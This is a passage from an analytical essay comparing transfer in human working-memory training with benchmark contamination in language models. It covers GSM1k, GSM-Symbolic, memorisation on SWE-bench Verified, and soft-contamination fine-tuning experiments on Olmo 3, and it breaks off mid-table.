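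Gobet and Sala objected that Au and colleagues had counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer, where placebo effects are small, with far transfer. They estimated the placebo effect in working-memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 at most. They also described a laboratory in Padua that repeatedly found medium to large benefits in older adults when the control group mostly filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another team used the same training with visual search as the control task and found no far transfer.

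This dispute is heated, but it changes the results little. If Au and colleagues are right that both kinds of control are equally good, the relevant figure in the table is the one corrected only for publication bias, which is 0.04 instead of 0.01. In the experiment by Redick and colleagues, n-back training did no better than either kind of control group.

A few recent trials report wider benefits. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026), 29 children had six training sessions, 30 were active controls and 30 had no training. The trained children improved at exact calculation but not at approximate calculation. The paper attributes this difference to how much each kind of calculation has in common with the training, which is essentially Thorndike's explanation. But a trial with groups of about 30 can reliably detect only effects of about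 0.7 standard deviations or more. An effect that large would be very surprising after six sessions, so the result needs to be replicated.

In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026), older adults who trained only working memory did better than active controls at remembering regular tasks, such as taking medication after breakfast. Those who trained a broader set of skills also did better at remembering one-off errands and tasks due at a set time. *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years* (2025) reports a modest gain on matrix problems, but the children trained attention rather than working memory.

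Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents*, confirmed in 218 students that those with better n-back scores were also better at algebra. They then gave 28 students 20 days of n-back training. The trained students' working memory improved, but their algebra did not improve more than that of 28 active controls or 22 untrained students.

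### Transfer in one direction

*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection to explaining transfer by similarity. Two tasks are equally alike in either order, yet training may transfer better in one direction. In one study, n-back practice helped people process sentence structure more than practice with sentence structure helped their working memory. The same objection applied to the Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

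The objection holds for similarity but not necessarily for identical elements. Suppose a simple memory task requires 10 elements, and a harder one requires those 10 plus 20 more. Mastering the harder task provides everything the simple one requires, but mastering the simple task provides only a third of what the harder one requires. Singley and Anderson's method would predict this asymmetry, because it divides the number of shared rules by the total number of rules in the new task. But the prediction requires a list of elements for both tasks, and research on working-memory training has mostly relied on broad labels such as "updating" and "maintenance".

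### Using the same design on models

None of these results is, by itself, evidence about machines. Nobody can control how forty hours of practice changes a person, while fine-tuning can alter every parameter of a model. The mathematics training that Huan and colleagues gave a language model plainly affected its scores on very different tests.

The design of the human experiments is more useful here than their results. A model with fixed parameters does not improve from taking a test once, and it has no expectations about its training, but it may score higher just from learning the required answer format. A developer could check for this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model for equally long on easy questions with the same answer format, much as Redick and colleagues trained one group on visual search. If Huan and colleagues had included such a copy, its score on the planning test would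 have shown how much of the large gain came from learning the format alone.

Selective reporting is at least as easy with models as with people. If fine-tuning has no real effect, chance will still slightly raise about 10 of 20 benchmark scores. A developer who publishes only those scores will seem to have found broad transfer. Readers can rule this out only if the developer names all 20 benchmarks before training starts and reports every score.

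## Grade-school arithmetic: new problems and altered problems

A developer can train a second copy of a model as a control, but outside researchers usually have only the finished model. Most companies keep their training corpora secret, so outsiders can't search them for test items. They can instead give the model new problems of the same kind, or the old problems with some details changed, and see whether its score falls.

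Researchers have tried both new and altered problems with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems suit school pupils and need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By mid-2024 the best models solved more than 95 percent of the 1,319 problems in the test set, but the questions and answers had been on the web for three years.

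### A fresh test of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on GSM1k, 1,205 new problems that the company Scale AI paid people to write. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and has to work out what selling price per share would make him $24. The answer is $44. The writers could not use language models, and Scale AI kept the problems private but promised to publish them by June 2025.

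A lower score on the new problems is evidence of overlap only if they are no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a second person solve each new problem without seeing the answer, and discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This and a further quality check reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than the old ones, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the answers in the two sets similar in size.

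They then checked how well the new problems matched the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was probably not harder. GPT-2, which is older than GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because even its largest version solved less than 1 percent of either set, which left little room to do worse on the new one.

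The table covers some of the models and gives the percentage of problems each one solved. The prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. The last column gives the drop with a different prompt, which had eight worked examples from elsewhere and used slightly different wording to ask for the answer. A minus sign means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
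|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

With this many problems, the standard error of a drop is about 2 points for a model that solves half of them and about 1 point for one that solves 93 percent. Yi's drop is therefore not chance, but many smaller drops could be. Changing the prompt also removed the drop for Phi-3-medium and produced one for Gemini. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL solved only 18.7 percent of GSM8K with the first prompt and did slightly better on the new problems. With the second prompt, it solved 76.0 percent of GSM8K and had a drop of 6.4 points. The first prompt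 probably led the model to give answers in a form that the scoring program missed, which hid the drop.

When a model's score drops with both prompts, as Yi's and Math-Shepherd's do, part of its GSM8K score must have come from something specific to the old items. That part was small, since Yi kept 82 percent of its score on the new problems and Math-Shepherd kept 91 percent. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many new problems.

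GPT-4o and the other leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, so memorised answers can't explain much of their scores. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models had become good enough at arithmetic not to need stored answers than that GSM8K was absent from their training. They pointed out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. The result doesn't show how far the skill extends. Training a model on 100,000 similar word problems would raise its score on both sets equally, even if the model got no better at geometry or at planning a budget.

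### Whether the model knows the text

Zhang and colleagues also looked for more direct signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a researcher can calculate how likely it is to produce a given GSM8K problem word for word. Models that gave the test set a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. That would account for only about 13 percent of the variation in the ranking. (The paper also prints 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would make the relationship considerably stronger.)

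Some models were exceptions. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test set the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-trained version assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models assigned the test set a high probability, and their published training corpus contained a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly dropped. Exposure to a few items evidently does not always raise the score.

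Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it gave the test set a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that information about GSM8K solutions had leaked in that way. They also suggested that a drop could occur without any exposure to the test set. A developer may save several versions of a model during training and release the one that scores best on GSM8K. Some of that version's advantage will be luck on those particular items, which won't carry over to new ones. A drop on a matched test is therefore evidence that the score depends on the particular items, but not necessarily that the model was exposed to them.

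### The same problem with other numbers

Writing a matched test is expensive. Scale AI paid its writers and checkers about $180,000. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper method in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then had a computer fill in each template in 50 ways.

The table shows one of the 100 problems in simplified wording. The names, the new numbers and the irrelevant clause are invented. The numbers lie within the template's ranges, and the clause follows the style of those that Mirzadeh and colleagues added in a separate test.

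| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tom has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys. How many balls are in the tube? | 14 |
| New name | Mei has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings her total to 62 toys. How many balls are in the tube? | 14 |
| New name and numbers | Mei has 57 building blocks, 38 stuffed animals and 64 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings her total to 290 toys. How many balls are in the tube? | 131 |
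| Irrelevant clause added | The same, but "five of the rings are a little smaller than the others" | 131 |

All four versions can be solved by the same procedure, subtracting the three known numbers from the total. A model that learned this procedure should solve them all, but one that stored the answer to the original should fail when the numbers change, much as people who had memorised letter sums had to start counting again when the letters changed. It might fail recognisably, by answering 14.

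Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows six of them, with the percentage of problems each one solved. The figure after the ± sign in the third column is the standard deviation across the 50 sets of 100 altered problems.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 ± 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-trained) | 87 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 22.3 |
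| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that every model did worse on the altered problems, but their figures show small gains for Llama 3 8B Instruct and o1-mini. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, and most of the decline came from changing the numbers. The researchers suspected contamination and also proposed that the models were reproducing steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning.

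They also made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so 60 minutes cost $31. Adding a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and adding a 25 percent discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. With two added conditions like these, Gemma's score fell from 79.1 to 41.8 percent, while o1-preview's rose slightly, from 92.7 to 94.0. Longer problems are harder for anyone, so Gemma's decline is poor evidence of overlap. The result for Phi-3.5-mini is more interesting. After fine-tuning on 10,000 problems with one added condition, it improved a little on other problems of that kind but became worse at problems with two added conditions.

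### Small samples and larger numbers

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that a hundred original problems are a small sample. If a model solves 88 of 100 problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 93 percent. Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1 percent on the altered problems is within that range.

Luck alone could also explain the spread in scores. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst results on the 50 altered sets differed by about 15 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found remarkable. If a model had an 82 percent chance of solving any problem, its best and worst results on 50 sets of 100 problems would typically differ by about 17 points.

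Ivanova and colleagues also argued that the altered problems were harder. In the toy problem, the answer is the number of bouncy balls, which the template sets between 85 and 200. The original problem had only 62 toys in total. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. These estimates concern a single template, which may not be typical.

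Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but they rejected them. In their view, anyone who understands a problem should solve every version of it and anyone who doesn't should solve none, so luck should play almost no part. That is a reasonable standard for understanding but a poor test for overlap, because a weak model that had never seen GSM8K would also solve some versions of a problem and fail others.

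In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and a better statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a statistically significant change, whereas chance alone would produce one in about one of the 20. The other 12 may still have drops too small to detect with 100 original problems.

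Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the altered problems contain larger numbers. After they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then tried other prompts. For Phi-2, the change disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, so it had probably understood the problems but miscalculated. For a small Gemma model, the change disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities before the solution, which suggests the model had been losing track of what each number referred to.

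Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. An earlier check by Mirzadeh and colleagues supports this finding for Gemma. The model got 98.9 percent of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the altered problems. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, far less than the drop of 7.9. But the effect vanished for both models when the worked examples used different wording, so the prompt may matter as much as the numbers even in these cases.

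A human control group, which GSM1k had, would help show whether the altered arithmetic problems are harder or just unfamiliar. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes such a comparison in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She and Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then repeated the puzzles with the alphabet reordered. People did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. The new puzzles were therefore not much harder in themselves, and the models must have relied on something that the usual alphabet provides.

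### Five small kiwis

Irrelevant clauses caused by far the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

This does not show that the models had memorised the original problems, because the clause also requires them to decide whether a detail matters, which the originals did not. Thorndike's theory gives no reason to expect practice with problems in which every number counts to improve that decision. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the clause, in the prompt. This was a much stronger hint than the one Gick and Holyoak gave their students, because it showed the whole method. Some models still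 did no better, so failure to find the method can't explain their errors. Others improved a great deal, including some that were weaker on ordinary problems.

The models may also have interpreted the clause sensibly, since someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may seem to want them left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published their problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new ones. With all 945 usable clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, such as "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". With only these clauses, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which could be chance.

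The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o was one of the 2024 models, and its drop in accuracy disappeared too, so the choice of clauses must explain most of the difference, not progress since 2024. A language model selected the clauses, and it may have removed exactly those that mislead language models. For example, it rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful pupil would ignore when asked about today's price. When a second model did the selecting, it kept 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12 percent, and accuracy still did not fall measurably. Having people solve the same problems would be a better check.

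Most of this evidence concerns English. Kosei Uemura, of the Canadian AI institute Mila, and colleagues created MGSM-Pro, which changes the names, numbers and irrelevant details in problems in nine languages. In many of the languages with little training text, scores fell sharply when the numbers changed. A model may therefore have a reliable procedure in English but a much less reliable one in another language, even though the arithmetic is the same.

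### Problems with a date

Competitions regularly produce new problems, so researchers don't have to commission them. If a model's training data ends in September 2021, it can't include a problem that first appeared that October. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 easily solved problems from Codeforces programming contests held before September 2021 but struggled with newer ones. The researchers concluded that it had probably trained on the older problems. The MathArena project similarly tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place.

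An abrupt fall at the end of a model's training data is hard to explain except by exposure, because contests don't become harder just when one model's data ends. A gradual decline would be weaker evidence of exposure. Contest organisers also record how many people solved each problem, so researchers can compare old and new problems of similar difficulty. As with secret test items, though, a new problem may still closely resemble an old one. Each contest can also be used only once, since its problems and solutions soon enter the training data of later models.

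### Bug fixes that models had read

Benchmarks for practical programming usually reuse public material. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's solution. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, and developers widely used it to measure progress.

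In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Some tests required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the report did not describe.

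About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. Near that limit, further gains may have to come from knowing what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, had added this setting around version 4.1.

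A success like this is stronger evidence of item-specific knowledge than a drop in score between two tests, because a model could hardly work out the name from general skill alone. But it is not clearly contamination, because the model may have learned the name from Django's release notes, which an experienced Django programmer might also remember.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, in up to 15 rounds each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some repairs or details of the task text from memory. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the bug report and the exact change to the code. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, OpenAI had another model check the clearest cases for leaks. The transcripts show that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks they had seen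 or how many points this added to any score, so its claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is plausible but unmeasured.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning produced fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no complete repair. *Separating signal from noise*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks are also broken. A lower score on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model has lost the help of memorised repairs. The two benchmarks, unlike GSM8K and GSM1k, were not matched, and broken tasks alone could account for much of the difference.

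## Paraphrased test items in an open training corpus: Olmo 3

Anyone can search the training data of Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI could not do this for Claude and Gemini when it questioned them about SWE-bench. Developers who call a model open often publish only its finished parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also published the training data, the code and copies of the models from each stage of training, partly so that researchers could trace a model's reasoning back to its training data.

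With such a model, researchers can look directly for overlap between training and test data instead of inferring it from a drop in scores. They can also confirm that a benchmark is missing from the corpus, add a known amount of overlapping material and measure the effect. Spiesberger and colleagues did both. They published their paper in February 2026 and revised it in November, when they replaced one experiment and changed some figures.

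### Finding paraphrases by their meaning

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on nearly 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They turned it into the chat model Olmo 3 Instruct by training it first to imitate good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data from these three steps and a 1 percent sample of the earlier data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

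Because a comparison of wording misses paraphrases, they compared embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. To compare two lists, researchers treat each as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of one arrow × length of the other)

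Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the embedding of Maria's pencil problem was (3, 4), that of the gardener's seed-packet problem (4, 3), and that of a football report (−4, 3). Drawn as an arrow, each embedding has a length of 5. The similarity of the two problems is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the similarity of Maria's problem and the football report is (−12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

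Two texts can be very similar without being duplicates, since two exercises about sorting lists may set different tasks. For each test problem, Spiesberger and colleagues therefore took the most similar 0.1 percent of texts in each dataset, picked 100 of them and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each pair was a duplicate. Fewer than 1 percent of pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60 to 85 percent of pairs above 0.8. Gemini also counted a training problem as a duplicate if it was harder than the test problem but included it. For example, one MBPP task asks whether two lists have any element in common, and a training exercise asks for all the common elements, which also shows whether there are any.

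### Duplicates of most test problems

The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9 percent of CodeForces problems (77.5 percent in the February version). It found none for MuSR, a set of long stories that test reasoning, where the closest training texts had a similarity of only about 0.4. It found exact duplicates of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose clues determine who has which drink, pet and so on. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a draft from between the two versions, gave that share as 70 percent.

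The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, although the Olmo team had built a tool to remove test items. The team has since corrected the problem. Ettinger and colleagues report ZebraLogic scores as a measure of reasoning, including 80.1 percent for their strongest model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. That model had its own reinforcement-learning data, so the copies in the Instruct data are not evidence that its score is inflated.

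The true share of CodeForces problems with semantic duplicates is probably higher than 75.9 percent, because Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1 percent of the data from the first stages of training. Checking more matches also raised the share they found, which would have been 28.4 percent if they had checked only the closest match to each problem.

The figure for MBPP is less reliable than it looks because Gemini, the judge, sometimes accepted unrelated pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues tested it by labelling some pairs by hand and having Gemini label each of them ten times. It wrongly accepted 4.5 percent of unrelated MBPP pairs. If a problem had 100 unrelated candidates and no real duplicate, a judge with that error rate would still wrongly find at least one duplicate 99 percent of the time. A second model rechecked the pairs that Gemini had accepted, which should have removed some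 of these errors. The average is stronger evidence of duplication, since about 40 of every 100 candidates for an MBPP problem were marked as duplicates, far more than errors of this kind would produce. For CodeForces, Gemini accepted no unrelated pairs in the check and missed 30 percent of the training problems that included the test problem.

The kinds of text the judge labeled as duplicates matter more than its error rate. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the pairs by how the training text was related to the test item.

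| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem that the same algorithm solves | 63.2% | 42.9% |

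The title of their paper calls this contamination "soft", and most of it resembles the test items less closely than a paraphrase would. One MBPP task is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string. The matching training exercise is to find the largest sum of any stretch in a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both if the programmer thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The string 100100 then becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, and the best stretch is the last five numbers, which sum to 3. But that conversion is most of the difficulty, and a model may have learned the method and still fail to apply it here, as happened with Gick and Holyoak's students.

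For CodeForces, Gemini's task was to judge whether having seen the training problem could help a model solve the test problem. This standard is much looser than Spiesberger and colleagues' own definition, which requires that learning to solve the example be enough to solve the item. It also comes close to judging whether transfer would occur, which the overlap is supposed to explain. Gemini had only the texts and not the scores, so the labels are at least independent of the results. Even so, 75.9 percent is less alarming as the share of problems that some training text might help with than it would be as the share of test questions paraphrased in the training data.

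Some of the duplicates would not help a model solve the test item. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Bob tries to limit how many Alice eats. The judge labelled a training text as an exact match, but the program in that text has Bob choose whatever lets Alice eat the most. Another text, matched to an MBPP task on the volume of a sphere, contains a line of C code that multiplies by 4/3. C evaluates 4/3 as 1 because both numbers are integers, so the line computes the wrong volume.

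### Training on half a benchmark

To find out how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. They then tested it on that half (the seen items), on the other half (the unseen items) and on a different benchmark from the same field.

The MuSR items in this experiment were murder mysteries. A program draws up a tree of facts about two suspects, covering means, motive and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into a long story. To make a semantic duplicate, Spiesberger and colleagues had GPT-4 write a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing one or all of the branches that did not affect the answer. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded each task five times and wrote five different working solutions. For ZebraLogic, the researchers shuffled the clues, reworded them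 or replaced categories, for example colours with shapes. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the step-by-step reasoning that Olmo learned to imitate.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the transfer ratios, which are relative to the gain on the seen half. The other benchmark is TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic and HumanEval (short Python tasks) for MBPP.

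| Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Ratio, unseen half | Other benchmark | Ratio, other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** none | 66.0 | 66.0 | | 28.3 | |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 0.97 | 27.7 | −0.03 |
| New stories, all irrelevant branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 1.02 | 29.8 | 0.07 |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | 36.9 | 36.9 | | 50.1 | |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 0.57 | 49.5 | −0.05 |
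| Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | | 49.3 | |
| Shuffled, replaced and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | | 50.4 | |
| **MBPP:** none | 46.4 | 46.4 | | 55.3 | |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 0.14 | 49.2 | −0.37 |
| Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 0.83 | 67.0 | 1.34 |

(The scores before training are for the whole benchmark. Two ZebraLogic rows have no ratio because training raised the seen score by only 2.3 points in one and lowered it in the other.)

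With exact duplicates of MuSR, the score rose from 66.0 to 87.9 on the seen half, a gain of 21.9 points, and from 66.0 to 87.3 on the unseen half, a gain of 21.3 points. The gain on the unseen half was therefore 0.97 times the gain on the seen half. The score on TrueDetective hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that a gain extends to new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

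Training on the exact text of a particular mystery and its solution added only about half a point. Nearly the whole gain must therefore have come from features that all the mysteries share, such as the two suspects and the three kinds of evidence against each. Thorndike would have called this identity of procedure. "Contamination" is also a slightly misleading name for this effect, since 125 new mysteries from the same program would presumably have raised the score just as much.

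A matched test like GSM1k would have missed this overlap, because the fine-tuned Olmo's score would hardly have dropped on newly written mysteries, even though it had trained on half the test.

### Copies against variations

Exact duplicates had quite a different effect on MBPP, raising the seen half by 16.6 points and the unseen half by 2.4, a ratio of 0.14, which suggests memorised answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a similar outcome for much smaller models, of up to 344 million parameters, trained on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test. Their scores rose through memorisation rather than generalisation, much as people memorised the letter sums.

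The reworded MBPP tasks produced a smaller gain on the seen half, 8.7 points, but most of it carried over to the unseen half, which gained 7.2 points. A model trained on five wordings of a task and five solutions has less to gain from memorizing any one of them. However, the ratio of 0.83 assumes that the untrained model scored the same on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues noted in February that it did about 6 points better on the second, unseen half. With separate starting scores of 43.4 and 49.4, the gains would be 11.7 and 4.2 points and the ratio 0.36. For exact duplicates, the ratio would fall from 0.14 to about zero. Varied material still transfers better than copies, but perhaps not nearly as well as the table suggests.

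The ZebraLogic results fit neither pattern. Training on exact duplicates raised the score, reworded puzzles had almost no effect, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by about 9 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that changing the categories also changed the reasoning that Olmo imitated, and that combining three alterations made the training puzzles too different from the test. The altered puzzles still counted as duplicates under their definition because the clues had the same logical structure. Like Hayes and Simon's monster-and-globe problems, they show that shared structure does not guarantee transfer.

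### A learned format or a learned skill

As with the planning test that Huan and colleagues used, much of the 21-point gain could come from learning the answer format.

One comparison suggests that Olmo learned more than the answer format. Claude Opus 4.5 solves 91.6 percent of the mysteries, and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini solves 84.0 percent. After a shorter run of training on exact duplicates, Olmo reached 87.1 percent when it imitated Opus and 82.5 percent when it imitated GPT-4.1 mini. Olmo could learn the answer format from either model, so the difference probably comes from the quality of the reasoning it copied. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-4.1 mini also reaches the wrong conclusion more often, and Olmo may have learned some of its errors.

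Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo on the non-duplicate texts from its own corpus whose embeddings were most similar to those of the test items. The MuSR score stayed between 65.3 and 68.6 percent, and they concluded that similarity of topic does not explain the gain. But the corpus contains nothing very similar to a MuSR mystery, so these texts can't have closely matched its topic or format. For ZebraLogic, the nearest texts were mostly easy puzzles of the same kind. Training on them cut the score from 36.9 to 22.9 percent, a large negative transfer, whereas a control for topic should have little effect.

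A better control would use easy two-suspect stories with the MuSR answer format. Adding a third suspect, or a clue that matters for some reason other than means, motive or opportunity, could show how general the skill is.

### Three other benchmarks, one close relative

The word "shallow" is based on the benchmarks that did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that two of them are weak tests. Olmo scored 28.3 percent on TrueDetective, close to what it would get by guessing, so the puzzles may be too hard for a modest improvement in reasoning about suspects to show. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect logic puzzles about pets and drinks to help with those.

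HumanEval is much more similar to MBPP, since both ask for short Python functions. The HumanEval score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, 1.34 times the gain on the seen MBPP tasks. The statistical evidence for this gain is also stronger than for the gain on unseen MBPP tasks. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the HumanEval gain is 2.2 times its standard error, compared with 1.5 times for unseen MBPP tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues were surprised by the HumanEval gain and suggested that their rewritten tasks were rich enough to require some generalisation. The solutions were also good teaching material, with an explanatory comment above every line of code.

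So the only benchmark that could reasonably be expected to improve did. The paper concludes that the gains mostly do not reach similar benchmarks, which is true of the three it tested but is weak evidence about near transfer. The evidence against very broad transfer is stronger. After training on MuSR duplicates, the MuSR score rose by 21 points, while scores on six tests of science, reading and common sense changed by an average of 0.1 points.

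A defender of the shallow reading could reply that HumanEval and MBPP draw on the same stock of programming exercises, so some of the rewritten MBPP tasks may be semantic duplicates of HumanEval tasks. This may be true, but if a different problem with the same algorithm counts as a duplicate, then almost any transfer between programming tests could be attributed to contamination, and no result could count as general skill.

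### A more realistic dose

In these experiments Olmo trained on one benchmark at a time, which no developer would do. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also mixed a smaller number of duplicates into ordinary training data. They chose MuSR because it was absent from the Olmo corpus, so they controlled all of the model's exposure to it. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four altered versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. For comparison, they trained a second model on all 10,000 ordinary examples and a third with exact copies in place of the altered versions. The settings closely followed the Olmo team's published recipe. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

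| Model | Half | Before training | Clean data | Altered versions | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
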